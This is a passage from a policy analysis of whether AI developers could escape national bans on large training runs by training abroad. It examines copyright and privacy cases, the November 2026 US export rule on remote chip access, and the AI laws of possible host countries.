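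Under other laws, the place of training can matter a great deal. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court in 2023. Getty accused Stability of copying millions of its pictures to train the model. Getty dropped this claim during the trial in 2025 because British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and it had no evidence that the training had happened there. Stability had used Amazon's servers in other countries.

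Getty also argued that offering the finished model in Britain amounted to importing an infringing copy. The judge accepted that a model could count as an "article" under the law, but rejected the claim because the model does not contain copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, which had appeared as watermarks on some generated pictures. It later won permission to appeal on the infringing-copy claim.

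Stability, whose head office is in London, avoided a British claim about training because the chips were elsewhere. It presumably rented them abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, but a developer could do the same to escape a territorial ban. However, Stability's training still came under the law of the country where it happened, and Getty is also suing the company in the United States. Lawmakers can also prevent this kind of escape by banning the import or distribution of models that would have been illegal to train at home. The AI Act goes some way towards this for copyright. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, and according to its preamble, this applies wherever the training took place.

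### Whether any Northern law forbids training

None of the main AI laws in the North prohibits a training run because of its size. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, comes closer to a ban on training. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce pictures of child sexual abuse. "Making" and "adapting" would cover training and fine-tuning. But fine-tuning such a generator takes so little computing power that nobody needs to do it in the Global South.

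Privacy law can bar a developer from training on particular data. In 2024 the social network X agreed, in proceedings before the Irish High Court, to stop using certain posts by European users to train its Grok models. Moving its chips abroad would not have exempted X, because European data-protection law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

The ban the Kenyan writer on the forum imagined therefore does not yet exist, at least for large models, and no developer is known to have fled such a ban. American export controls come closest to a Northern law governing who may train a large model in a third country, and they became much stricter in November 2026.

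### The American rule of November 2026

American export rules still apply to an Nvidia chip after it has left the United States and changed hands, and they cover many foreign products that incorporate American technology. This jurisdiction isn't clearly based on territory, nationality or effects, which is one reason other governments resent it. But it has a practical advantage over all three, because a developer who defies the rules may be unable to buy more chips.

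The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule that took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

Under one part of the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the site gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the measure of chip speed in American export rules. The same applies if the access goes to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes, or to any company whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

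The other part now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers chips sent to these countries especially likely to end up with prohibited users, and it can add more countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files monthly reports.

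A data centre cannot avoid the first part by importing chips for one customer and then renting them to another. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building. The rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company. A supplier has to ask the data centre for its checks on its customers, and if the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

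An exception covers recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, but not anything that generates text, pictures or software. ByteDance could presumably use the exception for a system that ranks videos, but not to train a language model.

### How much computing the threshold allows

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit ones:

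H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP
B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP

Dividing 12 million by these numbers gives 758 H100s or about 333 B200s. National Law Review gives the same chip values and calculates that five racks of 72 B200s would exceed the limit. At the power draw used earlier, 333 B200s need about 0.6 MW. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 MW.

The table compares the threshold with the reported Chinese rentals, again treating all the chips as B200s.

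| Customer and place | Chips | Million TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 | 7 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia (in talks) | 7,000 | 252 | 21 |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | 15,000 | 540 | 45 |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1,296 | 108 |

These deals are all well above the limit, and ByteDance's Malaysian plan is more than 100 times the limit. The limit still allows useful work. At 40% utilisation, 333 B200s could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in a little over four months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them about 13 months, and one the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years.

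A customer might try to rent 333 chips at each of four data centres and train across them with a method such as DiLoCo. If no efficiency were lost, the four together could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months. The rule adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which include sites joined only by a digital network if they share work as a single system. A distributed training run may well fit that description, but four unconnected operators might not know that they were part of one. Tan points out that customers can also hide behind shell companies, and that BIS already struggles to check where hardware goes.

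According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule is also unclear on whether a data centre has to add together the chips it rents to separate Chinese customers. If it does, the threshold of 12 million TPP applies to all those customers combined.

### What happens to the existing rentals

A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The rule doesn't define a significant volume, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. The law firms agree that the rule applies from publication and that the 90 days are only for existing arrangements, although The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that the measures as a whole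 begin after 90 days.

A cluster of 36,000 B200s that was already running could complete about half of a training run the size of Grok 4's in the ninety days before the deadline.

BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule in a way that makes past rentals look illegal. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now says the licence requirement has always covered data centres where a Chinese company rents more than half of the computing power, and advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Under this interpretation, a cluster built mainly for ByteDance needed a licence from the start. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable.

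They are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier guidance that providing computing capacity was not an export. They also go further than a policy statement from May 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). That statement warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military or weapons uses, and that a foreign company doing such training might lose access to American goods. A data centre operator in Malaysia could reasonably have read this as a warning about some customers, not a prohibition on serving all of them.

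The rule may also be challenged over BIS's authority. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises all of it, because that law covers exports of goods, software and technology, while renting out computing is a service. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation.

### Why the rule would not stop an American developer

If the United States banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and an American company moved its largest run to Malaysia, the data centre licence would not prevent the move, because the company is not Chinese. The five-country licence would not prevent it either, because companies with American headquarters are exempt. Washington would learn from the monthly reports where the chips were going, but the November rule would give it no grounds to stop them.

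This is deliberate, since BIS wrote the rule to keep chips from China and wants American companies to sell abroad. As a result, the strictest control on overseas computing so far does nothing to enforce a ban against the developers that have built most of the largest models, so the ban would have to bind them through their nationality.

An American developer that tried to escape that by moving its headquarters to Malaysia would lose the exemption and need a licence to import chips there. Changing nationality therefore makes hardware harder to get, at least in the five listed countries. A European developer fleeing a European ban would need the same licence from the start. Either could still rent from an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, or import chips into India or Kenya without a licence.

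BIS could easily use the rule's mechanisms against such a developer. WilmerHale describes a provision that lets BIS tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence to export specified items to certain persons or places. BIS could send Nvidia a letter naming the developer. The principle that a change of use counts as a new transfer would be even more useful, because it covers chips already installed abroad. If a future rule listed "training above 10²⁶ FLOP" as a prohibited use, data centres anywhere with American chips would need permission for such a run. BIS would face the same doubts about its authority as it does now, and would have to know what the chips were being used for.

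### A broader rule that the United States gave up

For a short time, American rules limited, on paper, how far American companies could move their computing. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country except 18 allies, nearly all of them in the North. In practice it shut out China and other countries under arms embargoes. All other countries had a limited allowance. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default for each as 790 million TPP, which a government could double by making security commitments to the United States.

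That allowance equals about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. If one developer had used a country's entire allowance of B200s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken almost ten months. The Nusajaya campus in Malaysia now has 584,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twelve times what the default allowance would have permitted.

Large cloud companies could get permission to build outside these allowances under certain conditions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that approved companies would have had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could have installed no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. These limits, which the new rule does not include, would have prevented a wholesale move to the South, although 7% of a hyperscaler's chips is still enough for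 a very large training run.

The Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, including some that companies trained abroad on American chips. This would have let the United States restrict exports of these models as well as of the chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule repealed most of it, including the control on weights. A developer who trains a model in Malaysia can now send its weights almost anywhere without an American licence.

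### What Congress and the president have proposed

The bill that BIS supported, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would extend export control law to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate's banking committee. It had not become law when the November rule came out.

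Tan says the bill would cover data centres both in the United States and abroad. The November rule leaves out those in the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. Chinese companies can therefore still rent there legally, although The Straits Times doubts that American cloud companies would take the risk. The bill would allow BIS to write rules but not require it to. Congress describes the bill's target as foreign adversaries, so the bill would probably not help against an American developer who rented chips in Malaysia.

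Part of the idea may become law by another route, the annual defence act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Another, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require that exported advanced chips be trackable. Neither had passed at that point.

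For enforcing a safety ban, the tracking matters more than the remote-access provisions, because a government that knows where every large group of chips is can at least ask what they are being used for. Nvidia has long objected that chip tracking was untested, but it now says it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are.

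On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centres in other countries, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. He said he was making the threat because China would take the data centres and he wanted companies to build in the United States.

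A tax like that would raise the cost of building abroad whether or not there was a ban at home. It would not raise the cost of renting there unless the owners passed the tax on to their customers. It also conflicts with the exemption for American companies that the president's administration had put into force the day before. Until there is a written policy, it indicates the president's current attitude more than what a developer would have to pay.

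### What the host countries' own laws forbid

People who worry that AI training will move to the Global South assume that the rules there are weaker. Six possible host countries have taken quite different approaches, and the table gives the main legal text in each and its date.

| Country | Main text on AI | What it means for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | general AI law, in force since March 2026 | prohibits training on data obtained or used in breach of privacy, copyright or security law |
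| Brazil | bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 and sent to the lower house | would prohibit developing certain systems, and require payment for copyrighted works used in training |
| India | guidelines of November 2025, which prefer existing laws to a new AI law | privacy and copyright law apply |
| Malaysia | voluntary guidelines of September 2024, with a bill promised | privacy and copyright law apply |
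| Kenya | national strategy of March 2025 | the Data Protection Act of 2019 applies |
| United Arab Emirates | non-binding charter of 2024 | a data-protection law of 2021 applies, with separate rules in some free zones |

Vietnam has a general AI law, while the United States has no federal one. The Brazilian bill would go further than the EU's AI Act by banning the development of prohibited systems as well as their use. These systems include those that produce child sexual abuse material and some autonomous weapons. If the bill becomes law in that form, developers could do some work in the EU that would be illegal in Brazil.

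Brazil has also enforced its existing law against a large AI developer. In July 2024 its data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models or pay a daily fine. The authority lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly what it was doing and make it easier to refuse. Meta had paused similar plans in Europe a few weeks before the order, at the Irish regulator's request, so moving from Ireland to Brazil would have done very little to help it avoid this kind of restriction.

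In India, by contrast, the government advised large platforms on 1 March 2024 to get permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. It dropped the demand for permission two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. The advice covered release, not training, but the reversal suggests that India would hesitate to hinder an industry it hopes to attract.

However, comparing the general strictness of these laws may be the wrong test, because a developer fleeing a ban needs only a country without that particular ban, even if its rules on privacy or hiring are strict. None of the six countries sets a maximum size for a training run, so a developer could legally train a model of any size in all of them, as it now can in the North. If the North banned large runs, these countries would become permissive by comparison without changing their laws.

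Permissive host countries might not stay permissive, because their governments can copy the ban or give in to pressure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules. The department may respond by restricting imports or by putting companies on the Entity List, which cuts them off from many American goods. Malaysia sells a great deal to the United States and could decide that hosting one forbidden training run is not worth the trouble. A government that already had a large cluster and strongly wanted its own advanced models might decide otherwise.

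### Host governments and the pull of Chinese chips

Tan expects host countries to object to controls on cloud computing because the checks would drive away customers and extend United States authority to buildings on their soil. The loss of customers could be substantial in Malaysia. Most analysts quoted by The Straits Times expect it to lose the most, because so much of its building boom has served Chinese demand.

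So far the hosts have been more accommodating in public than this suggests. Singapore said only that it was studying the rule and talking to the companies affected. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. China protested the loudest. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures.

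Some governments have bargained for better terms instead. The United Arab Emirates still needs licences for advanced chips, but A&O Shearman reports that BIS will presume that it should approve them, and that a separate rule in July had already given the country favourable treatment. A host that needs US approval for its chips has a strong reason not to shelter a developer fleeing an American ban, but that dependence would give it no reason to turn away one fleeing a European ban that the United States opposed.

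The main argument against using chips in this way is that hosts will buy Chinese ones. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares AI chips to satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for the measure and now regrets the result. Foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He thinks controls on AI chips will have the same effect, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

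Those chips all went to customers in China, so they are weak evidence of what Malaysia or Brazil could buy. Tan reports that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips for export. Satellites were also easier to build without America than advanced AI chips are, since Europe already had companies that could make them. Advanced AI chips depend on a few factories and machine makers already subject to American rules, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. BIS even claimed in its May 2025 guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break American export rules.

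The argument becomes stronger with time. A host that could buy enough Chinese chips would no longer need American approval, and a developer there could ignore any letter from BIS. The host would instead need approval from Beijing, which has its own reasons for deciding who gets its chips. Washington's frequent use of controls, in trade disputes as well as for security, gives hosts more reason to look for another supplier before they are asked to cooperate with a safety ban.
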